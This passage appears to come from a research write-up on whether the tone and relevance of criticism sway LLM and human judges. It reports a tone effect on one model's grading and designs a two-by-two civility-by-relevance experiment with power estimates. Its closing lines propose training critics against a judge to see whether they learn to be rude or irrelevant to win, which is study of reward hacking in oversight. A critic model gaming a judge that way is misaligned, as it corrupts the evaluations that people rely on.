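where *Δ* is how far the model's average grade is above the human average with neutral instructions, and *D* is how much the tone changes the model's average. A negative *A* means that the tone has moved the model closer to the human average. For DeepSeek V4 Flash, *Δ* was 0.543. If a rude prompt lowered its average by 0.2, *A* would be −0.2. For a model that was already 0.1 too strict, the same change would give an *A* of +0.2, and agreement would probably get worse.

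Among the seven models not built mainly for reasoning, those with a lower *A* tended to show a larger improvement in agreement (rank correlation −0.68). But the rude instructions also discouraged explanations, so tone was not the only thing that changed.

In signal detection terms, tone seems to have shifted the judge's criterion more than its sensitivity. If a critic's rudeness had the same effect, the judge would reject more answers, both wrong and right. This is conjecture, because the rude words in the experiment came from the person instructing the judge, and there was no critic or target whose credibility could change. A judge might ignore the same words from a critic, or hold them against the critic.

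### A two-by-two test with a judge

None of these four studies of language models had a critic address a separate judge while the researchers varied the relevance or civility of its criticism. An experiment that did so could work like this:

1. Choose a set of answers, half right and half wrong, that the judge can't easily check alone.
2. Write a relevant and an irrelevant objection to each answer. For a wrong answer, the relevant objection names the real flaw. For a right answer, it names a flaw that is plausible but doesn't exist.
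3. Write a civil and an uncivil version of each objection, with the same facts and about the same length.
4. Show each judge one version. Show some judges the answer without any criticism.
5. Record whether the judge accepts the answer, then ask for separate ratings of the proposer's and the critic's credibility.

The group without criticism would show whether an objection harms or helps its target. Wolfgang and Bhandari's experiment and the studies by Gierth and Bromme could not show this. The false objections would test whether politeness makes a critic more convincing about invented flaws as well as real ones.

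Right and wrong answers need separate results. Suppose judges who hear a civil objection accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. Incivility could then change their verdicts in several ways:

| Effect of incivility | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (Youden's *J*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Judges become stricter about everything | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
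| Judges stop listening to the critic | 85% | 60% | 25 points |
| Judges look harder at the disputed step | 80% | 30% | 50 points |

The critic's win rate would rise in the second and fourth rows, but the judges would be better at telling right answers from wrong ones only in the fourth. The credibility ratings would help explain the verdicts. For instance, if judges stopped listening because they disliked the critic, the critic's rating should fall much more than the proposer's.

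The experiment would need about 770 people, each judging one answer, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of civility on acceptance, from 60% to 50%. It would need about 3,100 to have the same chance of detecting a ten-point difference between the effect of civility when objections are relevant and its effect when they are irrelevant. Estimating these effects separately for right and wrong answers would double both numbers. Using models as judges would make samples this large affordable, but models may react to insults differently from people, so researchers would still need human judges to check the main result.

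Another version could let the proposer reply. If the proposer answered a rude objection with evidence, the judge might forget the insult, whereas a counterattack could make both sides less credible. Since objections written by hand can't show which kind of criticism a judge's verdicts would reward, researchers could also train critics against the judge and count how often the critics became rude or irrelevant.
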